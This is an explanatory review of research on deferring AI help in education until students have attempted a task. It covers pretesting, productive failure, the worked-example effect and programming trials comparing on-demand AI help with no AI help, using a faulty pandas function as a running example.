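# Deferred AI Assistance in Education: Attempting a Task Before Seeing the AI's Output

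## What is deferred AI assistance, and what is it compared with?

Deferred AI assistance requires students to attempt a task alone before they see an AI system's hint, explanation or answer. The concern is that students who can get the answer immediately may never do the thinking the exercise was meant to prompt. Programming and data-science courses are an obvious place to try it, because students can get working code from a chatbot without understanding the code. The main alternatives are to let students use the AI whenever they like, give them no AI, or show them the AI's output at the start.

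### One faulty function, four designs

A student in a data-science course receives a short function that somebody else wrote with pandas, a Python library for handling tables. Given a table with one row per child, the function should return the number of vaccinated children who caught chickenpox divided by the number of vaccinated children who did not. Students were told in the assignment not to round the result.

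```
def chickenpox_ratio(df):
    vaccinated = df[df["P_NUMVRC"] > 0]
    caught = vaccinated[vaccinated["HAD_CPOX"] == 1]
    return round(len(caught) / len(vaccinated), 5)
```

The column P_NUMVRC holds the number of vaccine doses, and HAD_CPOX is 1 for a child who had the disease. The last line has two mistakes. It divides by all the vaccinated children instead of only those who stayed well, and it rounds to five decimal places. If 5 of 100 vaccinated children fell ill, the function returns 0.05, but the answer should be 5/95, or about 0.0526. The rounding is easy to miss because it doesn't change the result in this example. The function is an illustration, but in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) describe both mistakes in their account of a real course.

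In this hint-writing task, the student writes a hint that would help the code's author fix it without giving away the fix. The student has to find the mistakes, work out what the author misunderstood, and suggest a way forward. The student sees a correct program for the same problem next to the faulty one. Suppose an AI system has also written a hint for this function, which explains the denominator but leaves out the rounding.

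With *no assistance*, the student compares the two programs, writes a hint and submits it without seeing any AI text. Most trials use this condition as their baseline.

With *on-demand assistance*, the page also has a button, labelled "Show ChatGPT Hint" by Singh and colleagues. The student may press it before reading any code, halfway through a draft, after finishing, or never, and then submits one hint. Because on-demand assistance only sets what students may do, it covers very different behaviour. A student who drafts a whole hint before pressing the button follows almost the same steps as one in the deferred design.

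With *deferred assistance*, the student first writes a hint alone. Only after that does the AI's hint appear, without a button press, along with an instruction to compare the two. The student then revises the first version. A student whose draft dealt with the rounding but missed the denominator can now cover both. In the instructions for their version, Singh and colleagues warned students that the AI's hint could be wrong or incomplete and that checking it was up to them.

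In an *answer-first design*, the student sees the AI's hint on opening the page, reads it, looks at the code with the hint in mind, and then writes or edits. Singh and colleagues had no such group in their trial, though they cite an earlier exercise in which students started with an AI-written hint and tried to improve it. A textbook that prints the worked solution before the problem follows the same order.

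### Attempt gates and time gates

Designers can hold back help in two ways, and people tend to call both "delay". An attempt gate unlocks help once the learner has submitted an attempt, while a time gate unlocks it after a fixed period, whatever the learner has done.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools from a university course on mathematical proof. One used the attempt gate, commenting on homework only after the student had submitted a written proof. The other, a chatbot, took questions from students who had not yet tried anything, which makes it on-demand assistance.

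The clearest example of a pure time gate is the experiment in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025). Students in a Berlin laboratory had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook before a test. One group had an AI tutor beside the text throughout, another got the tutor after ten minutes, and a third never got it. Students in the second group did not have to produce anything during those ten minutes and could not take notes. They got the tutor at the same time however closely they had read.

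Time gates are older than chatbots. Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, report that Cognitive Tutors, teaching programs then used in hundreds of schools, paused before giving "bottom-out help", the final hint that reveals the answer. Their own calculus tutor combined a ten-second wait after a request with a warning of a "substantial delay" and an instruction not to request help unless students really needed it. A ten-second wait makes asking slightly annoying, while a ten-minute wait gives students substantial time to study, so it seems unwise to apply conclusions about one to the other just because both are time gates.

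Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared nearly all of these arrangements in *To Trust or to Think*, though with people making decisions rather than students on a course. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar and contained less. In the "update" condition, they chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer, which is an attempt gate. In the "wait" condition, they watched a message about image processing for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared, which is a time gate. Other participants got the suggestion immediately, by clicking a button, or not at all. Buçinca and colleagues counted the button as a light way of making people think, since a person has to decide to ask. Education research usually treats the same button as a temptation, so whether on-demand help looks like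 restraint depends on what it is compared with.

Students can get around either gate. When the task is to write a hint, a student can satisfy an attempt gate in seconds by typing "Check your code", and a student can simply wait out a time gate. But even a poor attempt gives the student something to compare with the AI's version, while waiting may not. However, a strict attempt gate shuts out students who cannot start, who may need help most, whereas a time gate eventually opens for everyone.

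Some designs are mixtures. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students wrote an essay on their own for about 30 minutes before a chatbot became available, but they could use a key to move on early once they felt they had finished. Both groups wrote under these same conditions and differed only in the chatbot they used afterwards, so the study illustrates the design but doesn't test it.

Both terms describe when students get help but don't specify what kind. Once help was available, the hint-writing students saw the AI's own attempt at their task, the proof students got comments on their work, and the economics students got an open chat window. A good result for one kind of help may not carry over to the others.

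### The assistance dilemma

Holding back help can be useful even when the student wants it and it is often right. In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven, drawing on experiments with Cognitive Tutors, named the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. Chen and colleagues, including Koedinger, explain that too little help can leave a student stuck, while too much can replace the activity from which the student would have learned.

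Both problems can arise with the chickenpox function. A student who starts from the AI's hint reads that the denominator contains the wrong children, and then has little reason to trace which rows each line of code keeps, which is a large part of what the exercise is meant to train. Without the hint, another student may find 0.05 plausible and write that the code seems fine, so they don't practise much debugging either.

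The dilemma has no general solution. Eason Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (2026) draws on a theory of instruction in which the right amount of help depends on the kind of knowledge. Under this theory, practice improves routine skills, while activities such as explaining one's own reasoning improve understanding. Deferral is one possible answer, withholding help at first and giving it afterwards. It is fairly blunt, since the same rule applies to a student who needs thirty seconds and one who would need an hour.

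### Over-reliance and cognitive load

Over-reliance means accepting AI output without checking it, or using it in place of the thinking that the task requires. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly defines it as accepting incorrect outputs or inappropriately delegating decisions.

The first part requires a flaw in the AI's output. Our student reads the AI's hint, assumes it is complete, and submits a hint about the denominator alone, which leaves the rounding bug unaddressed. In its guidance for people who build AI products, Microsoft counts accepting incomplete output as over-reliance, along with accepting wrong output, and a hint that misses a bug is incomplete. Buçinca and colleagues focus on a narrower case, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion but would have chosen better alone. To establish that, a researcher has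 to know what the person would have done alone, and a first draft is direct evidence of it. If the draft flagged the rounding and the revision dropped it, the AI's hint is the likely reason. If a student with on-demand access to the AI submits the same final hint, the researcher can't tell whether that student ever noticed the rounding.

The second part can happen even when the AI is right, for example if its hint covers both mistakes and the student pastes it in without reading it. A hospital might see little harm in a doctor following a correct recommendation too quickly, but the student has skipped the exercise. Chen calls this "answer outsourcing" and contrasts it with under-reliance, the dismissal of valuable feedback. An example of under-reliance would be a student who keeps a vague hint after the AI has explained the denominator clearly.

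Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. To write the hint, the student has to keep in mind what the ratio should be and what each line of the function does, while guessing what the function's author misunderstood. The AI's hint can reduce some of that load, but in the deferred design it also adds some, because the student then has to compare and judge two hints.

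Less cognitive load is not always better for learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, accept that handing parts of a task to AI can free working memory, but point out that this does not necessarily lead to deeper engagement with the material. The student may use the freed capacity on the harder part of the problem, or may not use it at all. Too much load is also a risk, because a student struggling with two programs and two hints may start copying without judging them.

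### Why good work with AI does not show learning

If a student writes an accurate, well-phrased hint while the AI's hint is on the screen, a reader can't tell from the student's hint whether the student understood the mistake or reworded the AI's hint.

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before generative AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it varies with temporary conditions, such as an AI hint on the screen. To measure learning, a researcher has to remove the hint and set an unaided test, in this case perhaps a different function with a different wrong denominator.

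Many studies have not made clear whether students could use AI during the assessment. *The Wrong Test* (2026), an academic's essay on how educators measure learning, describes an analysis by Deng and colleagues that pooled experiments on ChatGPT in education. Of the 51 studies behind the analysis's estimate for performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Yan and colleagues criticise the same analysis for setting out to study "student learning" and then reporting "academic performance".

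Unaided tests also differ in how much they can show. Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested their students in the laboratory straight after the study period, once staff had made sure that the tutor and textbook windows were closed. Singh and colleagues gave their test at the end of a four-week course, some time after the hint-writing exercises, and relied on an honour code to prevent students from using outside AI. The laboratory test gives more assurance that students worked alone, but the course test comes closer to measuring whether learning lasted. However, everything else the students did during the course also affects their scores.

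### What a fair comparison must hold constant

If deferred students wrote better hints than on-demand students in a trial, the early attempt might not be the cause, because the two groups would also differ in other ways.

Every deferred student sees the AI's hint, while an on-demand student may never press the button, so the deferred group might do better simply because more of its members read the hint. Deferred students also write two drafts instead of one, and people often improve a text when they go back to it, with or without AI. Writing twice also takes longer, and the extra time might itself explain a difference between the groups. Chen notes a similar worry about self-explanation, or putting one's reasoning into words, whose benefits may disappear once the comparison group gets the same amount of time for extra practice.

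The cleanest comparison would change only when students see the AI hint. Both groups would see the same hint, write two drafts and work for the same number of minutes, but one group would see the hint before the first draft and the other after it. Singh and colleagues kept the content of the help the same by generating and storing one hint in advance for each faulty program. They let exposure to the hint, the number of drafts and time vary, and did not adjust for time in their analysis because they wanted to compare the designs as a course would use them. That choice makes sense for a teacher deciding which exercise to set, but it makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

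Students in the proof course received the gated tool and the chatbot together and chose between them, rather than being randomly assigned to one. Comparing the two tools therefore also means comparing the kinds of student who preferred each.

Fischer and colleagues fixed total study time at 25 minutes for everyone, so neither group studied for longer. But students who had to wait ten minutes for the tutor had only fifteen minutes with it, while the others had all 25. Giving both groups equal time with the tutor would have required a longer session for the group that waited.

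## Why might an attempt before help improve learning?

Psychologists compared attempting a problem first with getting help first long before students had chatbots, and researchers have since repeated the comparison in mathematics with explanations written by a language model. The older work suggests that even a failed attempt could help in three ways. It may make the answer easier to remember once students see it, show them which part of a problem they don't understand, or give them a more accurate idea of what they can do alone. Other researchers think that beginners should see a solution first, and some experiments support this view.

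### A wrong guess can make the answer easier to remember

People often remember information better if they first try to answer a question about it, even when they get the answer wrong. Psychologists call this the pretesting effect. Giebl (2023), in *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, describes a demonstration by Kornell, Hays and Bjork. Participants studied 60 pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". For half of the pairs, they saw both words for 13 seconds. For the other half, they saw only the first word, had eight seconds to guess its partner, and then saw the full pair for five seconds. Most of the guesses were wrong, but participants later recalled more of the pairs they had tried to guess. The total time was the same for every pair, so extra time can't explain the difference.

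A wrong guess might help because "whale" brings related ideas to mind, such as the sea, fish and size. When "mammal" appears, the person can connect it with those ideas, which gives them more ways to recall it during the test. Guessing may also make people curious, or make them notice that they don't know the answer, so that they read it more carefully. Giebl cites evidence that people benefit more when their guess is related to the answer, so someone who knows nothing about a topic may gain little from guessing.

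*Answer First or Google First?* (Giebl, Mena and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea with programming. The participants were 240 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, none of whom had taken a programming course. Of these, 148 had never taken a course that involved code, and 92 had seen some code in a course such as psychological statistics.

All the students read short lessons on variables, if-statements and for loops in a simplified form of Python. They then had to write code that groups students by exam grade. This harder task required lists, which the lessons had not covered. Half the students had to work on the task for at least four minutes before they could use Google, and then had six minutes with the page they found. The other half went to Google after 20 seconds and had ten minutes with the page. The search engine was a simulation, so every search led to the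 same page, which explained lists by sorting drivers by speed. After a ten-minute distraction, everyone answered 29 multiple-choice questions on applying the concepts to new tasks.

None of the students solved the task before searching, but those who tried did better on the final test:

| Programming experience | Attempt, then Google | Google straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Some (92 students) | 64% | 55% |
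| None (148 students) | 48% | 46% |
| All (240 students) | 56% | 50% |

The differences for the whole sample and for students with some experience were statistically significant, but the two-point difference among complete beginners was not. The study can't establish that an attempt helps only people who already know something, because the gap between the two groups' gains was small enough to be due to chance. Each question had three options, so a student who guessed every answer would score about 33%. The beginners' scores were not far above that in either condition, which suggests that many of them found the material too hard whichever order they followed.

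The pretesting effect may not be the only reason for the improvement. Among students with some experience, those who made an attempt scored 64% on the concepts from the opening lessons, compared with 53% for those who went straight to Google. On the concepts from the Google page, the scores were 64% and 57%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pretesting can explain only the improvement on the Google material, because the students had already read the lessons when they made their attempt. The attempt probably made them recall those lessons, and recalling something is a good way to remember it. The same could happen in a hint-writing task, because a student who drafts a hint alone has to remember how pandas selects rows, and gets that practice whatever the AI's hint contains.

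The screen automatically took the students who didn't attempt the task first to Google, so their condition was closer to an answer-first design than to on-demand assistance. Given the choice, many probably still wouldn't have tried first. In follow-up experiments with trivia questions, Giebl again found that people recalled more when they thought before searching, but 81% of participants said they usually searched immediately.

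### Failure can show students what they need to learn

In productive failure, a teaching method developed by the education researcher Manu Kapur, students try to solve a problem before they are taught the method, and then have a lesson that builds on their attempts. Suppose a class that has never heard of standard deviation has to decide which of two basketball players scores more consistently. One student subtracts each player's lowest score from the highest, which ignores all the games in between. Another adds up the differences between each score and the player's average, and finds that the positive and negative differences cancel out. The teacher then compares these attempts with the standard formula and explains that squaring the differences stops them from cancelling. A student who has just run into that problem can see why the squaring is needed, while a student who gets the formula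 first may just memorise the step.

Productive failure requires more from the explanation than pretesting with word pairs, where seeing the right answer is enough. The attempt makes students use what they already know and find where that knowledge falls short, and the lesson then has to address that gap.

A 2021 meta-analysis that Kapur co-wrote pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies of problem-solving followed by instruction versus the reverse order. Students who solved problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and the ability to apply it to new problems (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). At that effect size, the average student in the problem-first group would score higher than about 64% of the instruction-first group. There was essentially no difference in carrying out procedures (−0.03) across the 51 comparisons that measured it. These results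 suggest that, in a programming course, a first attempt would do more to help students understand why a denominator is wrong than to help them write the pandas code for the right one.

The effect also depended on how teachers used the method:

- It was larger, between 0.37 and 0.58, in studies that followed Kapur's design closely. The features that best predicted a large effect were a lesson that built on students' own solutions, group work, evidence that students had produced several solutions, and discussion during the lesson.
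- It grew with students' age. Among children in the second to fifth grades, the average slightly favoured instruction first (−0.09).
- For general skills, such as designing a fair experiment, instruction first also had a small advantage. A student who doesn't know what a fair experiment looks like may not notice that theirs has failed.

The meta-analysis also estimates the true effect at 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It would be odd for such a correction to more than double an effect. The method uses only statistically significant results, so 0.87 probably describes the studies that found a benefit rather than productive failure in general, and 0.36 seems a safer guide.

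Deferred AI assistance usually lacks some of the features that made productive failure work. In Singh and colleagues' exercise, students worked alone, and the hint was generated in advance, so it couldn't address an unusual misunderstanding in a student's draft. The homework tool in Chen and colleagues' proof course is closer to Kapur's design because it commented on what each student had written. Working alone may matter less, since the meta-analysis suggests that in studies lasting only a few hours, individual work is more suitable than group work.

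### Help from the start can make people overestimate themselves

A student who has help from the beginning may finish an exercise without finding out how much of it they could have done alone. If they credit the result to their own ability, they may stop studying too soon. A student who tries first at least knows whether they got stuck.

*Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments on general knowledge, memory for specific events, and problem-solving. The participants were 2,440 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People judged their own ability more accurately when help came after a delay, and also when they had to choose to get it.

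The result about choice weakens this evidence for deferral, because pressing a help button is also a choice. These experiments give a reason to avoid showing help automatically at the start, but they don't show that requiring an attempt first is better than providing a help button.

But choosing to get help doesn't always prevent overconfidence. In *The Impact of Assistance Types on The Overconfidence of Help-Seekers* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 126 college students answered ten general-knowledge questions. One group could search the Chinese search engine Baidu, another could ask the experimenter, and a third had no help. The students then predicted how many similar questions they could answer alone, and answered ten more without help. Those who had used Baidu overestimated themselves more than either of the other groups did.

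In a second study, with 192 students, Bi and colleagues asked some participants to keep thinking about the question while they looked for help. This reduced overconfidence among those who used the internet, but not among those who asked a person. A course might get some of the benefit of requiring a draft before AI help by just telling students to keep thinking, which is much less demanding.

Similar overconfidence can arise when the help is a worked solution. In *Performance Expectancies Moderate the Effectiveness of More or Less Generative Activities*, pupils who studied worked examples overestimated their test scores by an average of 7.79 points, while those who solved problems overestimated theirs by 1.01. These averages include predictions that pupils made before the lesson, so the gap may partly reflect lower scores in the worked-example group rather than a change in how pupils judged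 themselves.

Students who judge their ability accurately still have to act on that judgement to learn more. A student who realises that they can't debug a function might read the AI's explanation more carefully or practise on another function. Self-assessment is therefore a less direct route to better test scores than the other two mechanisms, but it may still matter over a whole course, in which students decide for themselves what to revise. Cognitive forcing, the use of obstacles that make people think before they accept advice, has the different aim of stopping them from following bad advice.

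### Does a longer attempt help more?

If the effort of trying to answer is what helps, people should learn more when they try for longer. Vaughn, Hausman and Kornell (2016) tested this, mainly with trivia, in *Retrieval attempts enhance learning regardless of time spent trying to retrieve*. Online participants saw a question, such as which country dominoes come from, and were shown the answer either immediately or after 5, 10 or 30 seconds. They didn't know in advance how long they would have, so they had no reason to try less hard at the start of a long attempt.

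The table gives the share of answers people recalled in the final test of each experiment, with attempts of all lengths combined. The third and fourth experiments left out the 30-second attempts.

| Participants | Material | Final test | Answer straight away | Attempt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Trivia | Same session | 76% | 84% |
| 49 | Trivia | Two days later | 56% | 64% |
| 97 | Trivia | Same session | 64% | 81% |
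| 68 | Trivia | Two days later | 56% | 68% |
| 57 | Trivia | Same session | 80% | 85% |
| 43 | Word puzzles | Same session | 46% | 65% |

An attempt helped in all six experiments, but its length made no statistically significant difference in any of them. People found more correct answers during the longer attempts, so at least some of them were still trying after five seconds, and giving up early doesn't explain the result. In the experiment with 57 participants, Vaughn and colleagues looked separately at facts that people said they hadn't known. Participants later recalled 76% of these after seeing the answer immediately, and 80%, 84% and 81% after attempts of 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

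In the two experiments that varied how long the answer stayed on the screen, people remembered more when they saw it for seven seconds instead of two. If the same is true of hint-writing, teachers should focus less on making the first attempt long and more on giving students enough time to compare their draft with the AI's hint.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to programming. Someone can search their memory for the name of a country in five seconds, but a student may need more than 30 seconds just to read an unfamiliar function. A longer attempt might also let the student test a second idea after the first one fails, which is an important part of productive failure and has no real equivalent in trivia. The experiments are good evidence that a short attempt can be worthwhile, but they don't show whether ten minutes of debugging is better than two.

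### The case for showing beginners a solution first

Beginners often learn more from studying a worked solution than from trying to solve the same kind of problem themselves. This worked-example effect is the main reason to doubt that everyone should try first. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed, attributes this effect to the limits of working memory.

*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2019) argues that beginners who have to find a method themselves remember little of the lesson that follows, because the search uses much of their working memory. New information must pass through working memory to reach long-term memory, and working memory can process only about four new items at once. On this account, a worked solution removes the search and lets the student concentrate on how the method works.

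The theory applies mainly to material with high "element interactivity", meaning that students have to consider many parts together. Ashman and colleagues give the example of animals in a forest. A student can learn the animals' names one at a time, but to predict what happens to the hawks if the number of slugs falls, the student has to remember that thrushes eat slugs, that hawks eat thrushes, and that a shortage of one affects the next. Someone who already knows this food chain can recall it as a single item, so the problem has fewer interacting parts for an expert than for a beginner.

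Ashman and colleagues tested the prediction with children aged about ten at an Australian school. The children calculated what share of the energy used by each light bulb came out as light, to find the most efficient bulb. For example, a bulb that takes in 60 joules a second and gives out 6 as light is 10% efficient. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in this calculation, twice the supposed limit of working memory. All 64 children had the same lesson and the same problems, but 34 had the lesson first and 30 had the problems first. The children who had the lesson first did better on later questions like those they had practised, but the groups did not differ on questions that required them to apply the idea in a new way.

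A second experiment, with 71 children, added another step to the problems. This time, the children who had the lesson first did better on both kinds of question. As cognitive load theory predicts, starting with the lesson had a broader advantage when the material was more complex.

The children were in the age group for which the meta-analysis also found a slight advantage for instruction first, so this result may not contradict productive failure as directly as it seems to. University students could respond differently, although adults who have never programmed are still beginners.

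The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fair test. Ashman and colleagues object that many studies in favour of productive failure changed more than the order of teaching. In one, the two groups had different teachers. In the meta-analysis, the randomised experiments included on average only 32% of the recommended features of productive failure, against 77% for the classroom studies without random assignment. Supporters can therefore object that the randomised experiments tested a poor version of the method, and critics that the more faithful studies didn't isolate its effect. Both objections seem reasonable. For deferred AI assistance, however, the randomised experiments may be the better guide, because withholding a hint also leaves out most of Kapur's design.

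Some of those experiments give little support to either side. *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (Loibl, Tillema and colleagues, 2020) found that instruction first was better for procedural fluency, and that delaying instruction did not by itself improve conceptual understanding. *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks* (Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga) found no difference in conceptual knowledge between the two orders, whether element interactivity was low or high. The null result for complex material does not fit cognitive load theory's prediction that examples should come first for such material.

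### What each side predicts for beginners and advanced students

*Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2019) reviews studies supporting each order and examines whether the better one depends on element interactivity, the type of knowledge, and how much the learner already knows. The clearest disagreement is about beginners.

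A beginner looking for the mistake in the chickenpox function may not know how pandas selects rows. They then have to work out what the square brackets do, which children each line keeps, and which children belong in the denominator. Cognitive load theory predicts that this will overwhelm them, and that they would learn more by studying an explained solution and then debugging a similar function. Productive failure predicts that the attempt will help, as long as the student knows enough about ratios to suggest something and the explanation addresses it. In the study by Giebl and colleagues, students without programming experience scored 48% with an attempt and 46% without one, which doesn't clearly support either prediction.

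An advanced student can read the line that selects vaccinated children as a single step. For this student, cognitive load theory gives much less reason to avoid an early attempt, which may even be the better choice. Ashman and colleagues discuss two relevant studies by Glogger-Frey and co-workers. Learners in the first did better if they studied worked examples before a lesson, but in the second, which gave learners more practice, they did better if they tried to invent a solution. Sweller and a colleague attribute the reversal to the practice, which would have made the learners more expert and so reduced the number of parts they had to think about at once.

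Productive failure also predicts that an advanced student will benefit, but only if the problem is hard enough. A student who immediately spots the wrong denominator already understands what the AI would explain. That student may need a function with a less obvious mistake, while the beginner may need an easier function for an attempt to be useful.

The hint-writing task is easier for a beginner because it includes the correct program. Before the AI's hint appears, the student can already see that the two programs divide by different groups of children. Deferral withholds the explanation of the mistake but not the solution, so the worked-example objection is weaker here than it would be for a beginner who had to write the function from scratch.

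## How does on-demand AI help compare with no AI help?

Making students wait for AI help only makes sense if on-demand help harms their learning. In most programming trials, students with AI did better on the exercise they used it for. Their results after the AI was removed vary much more, and only some support the concern that they learned less.

### Better exercise scores without better test scores

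In 2026, Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues published one of the larger programming trials, run in an introductory course in Munich. The Technical University of Munich's *Study Results* gives the figures. Students had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers by splitting the work between threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. One group could use ChatGPT, which would write the whole solution on request. A second could use Iris, the university's own AI tutor, and a third had only ordinary web resources.

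Iris can read a student's code and test results but does not give the solution. Technical University of Munich's *An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education* lists four levels of help: a hint about which lines to look at, a guiding question, general advice on strategy, and an example of a similar problem. Students could ask for any of these before writing any code, so both AI groups had on-demand assistance.

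| | ChatGPT (88 students) | Iris (91) | No AI (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Frustration | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

The ChatGPT group scored more than twice as high on the exercise as the group without AI, and significantly higher than the Iris group. But all three groups improved by similar amounts from a knowledge test before the exercise to one after it, and they scored about the same on a code-reading test.

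Students with AI were less frustrated than those without it and learned as much. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) nevertheless describes unrestricted ChatGPT as a "comfort trap" that hides weaker engagement and less learning. Students did rate ChatGPT as easier to use than Iris and better at resolving their problems, but the test results didn't show that ChatGPT users had learned less. There is also only weak evidence that Iris motivates students more than ChatGPT does. Only Iris users were significantly more motivated than students without AI, but the difference between Iris and ChatGPT users was small enough to be due to chance.

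A more serious problem is that Bassner and colleagues kept 275 of their 452 participants after applying quality filters. If the filters removed different kinds of students from each group, the groups may no longer have been comparable. The single 90-minute session also left little time for any difference in learning to develop.

Younger beginners showed a similar pattern in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), by Kazemitabaar and colleagues. In this trial, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 had ten sessions of Python, with or without Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code. Contractor and Reyes compare the results with those of other trials in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). The Codex group did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but scored 61.3% on an immediate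 unaided test, against 62.9% for the other group. A week later, the Codex group was 0.41 standard deviations ahead at modifying code, a borderline result. They were also more eager to keep learning to program, which could matter more to a young learner's progress than a small difference in test scores.

Contractor and Reyes also describe two laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, in which German university students practised Python with or without ChatGPT and then answered 20 coding questions unaided. The ChatGPT groups scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher, but with 107 and 69 participants, neither difference was statistically significant. In the larger experiment, a fault stopped students from copying and pasting, which may have kept them from using ChatGPT in the least useful way.

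### When the hints stop

Other researchers gave students AI hints over several weeks, then switched them off for some exercises to see how the students coped.

Pankiewicz and Baker (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*, compared students with and without AI hints in an object-oriented programming course in Warsaw. They randomly assigned 132 students to two groups, though only 93 submitted any work on the voluntary practice platform. Both groups got the platform's usual error messages and test results. On 38 of the 46 exercises, one group also got a hint from GPT-3.5 whenever a submission failed. Neither group got AI hints on the other eight, which were slightly harder and drew on earlier exercises.

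While the hints were on, both groups succeeded on about 48% of first attempts, and the hint group did slightly better on later ones. The hint group also used the platform's own feedback less. Its median student opened the details of a failed test after 32% of wrong submissions, compared with 71% in the other group. Students seem to have used the AI hints in place of that feedback, and they stopped doing so when the hints were turned off.

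On the eight exercises without hints, students who had got used to hints were less successful over the first six attempts and caught up only from the seventh. Yet they took 375 seconds less on average to solve an exercise. Pankiewicz and Baker think that the students had come to rely on the hints but had also learned from them. The time saving is the weaker finding because it covers only successful submissions, so a group can look faster if its slower students give up.

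*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 257 students in a first-semester course. For the first half of the exercises in each of 14 modules, 129 students got GPT-4 feedback on compiler errors, which occur when a program breaks the language's rules and can't run. The other 128 got only the standard error messages. Nobody got AI feedback on the second half of the exercises.

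Persistence is hard to judge from the number of attempts, because a student who submits ten versions may be making progress or just guessing. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured "wheel spinning", which they defined as seven or more submissions without a solution. With AI feedback, students' final scores were about three percentage points higher, wheel spinning was about 2.5 points less common, and students were less likely to spend an unusually long time on an exercise. But on the hardest exercises, the reduction in wheel spinning was not statistically significant.

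Almost all of these benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped. On hard exercises, students who had received AI feedback were still less likely to take unusually long, but this was the only significant result among 16 comparisons and may well be due to chance. These students did no worse than the control group, so the results are not evidence of harm. The feedback seems to have helped them finish particular exercises without teaching them much that carried over. They also had few chances to learn from it, since fewer than 10% of submissions contained a compiler error.

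Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) got a better result from a very similar design in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*. They also provided GPT-4 hints for the first half of each module, and once the hints stopped, students who had received them outperformed the control group on five of the six most common types of error. Since one result was mixed, one showed the benefit fading and one showed an apparent gain, it would be wrong to say that the benefits of AI hints always disappear.

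These three trials are imperfect tests of on-demand help because students got a hint only after submitting code that failed. The platform therefore loosely required an attempt, and most students presumably tried to write something that worked. The result from Zhou and colleagues should concern supporters of deferral, because the benefits didn't last even though students had to make an attempt before each hint.

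### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

The strongest evidence of harm in programming comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study of 52 developers with more than a year of Python experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and all could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took an unaided quiz.

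The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a fairly large difference (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned from having to fix these errors. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea behind productive failure, but the experiment didn't test it because it didn't vary how many errors people ran into.

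Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
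| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. They wrote their own code and fixed their own errors, though they could have asked for the solution at any point. The top two scorers got the code from the AI first and then worked out why it worked, which deferral would forbid. Two people are far too few to recommend that approach, but their scores fit the argument for showing people a solution and having them study it.

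The developers chose how to use the AI, so comparing these groups can't establish which habits cause better learning. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, makes the same point in its summary of the study. A developer who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio or found it easier to learn.

The instructions may also have encouraged participants to let the AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than a student with an exam coming up. But many students also face deadlines and care mostly about finishing the exercise, so the set-up is fairly similar to ordinary homework.

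Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss from coding agents, which need much less human involvement than chatbots to complete a task. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Why mathematics practice and essay writing gave opposite results

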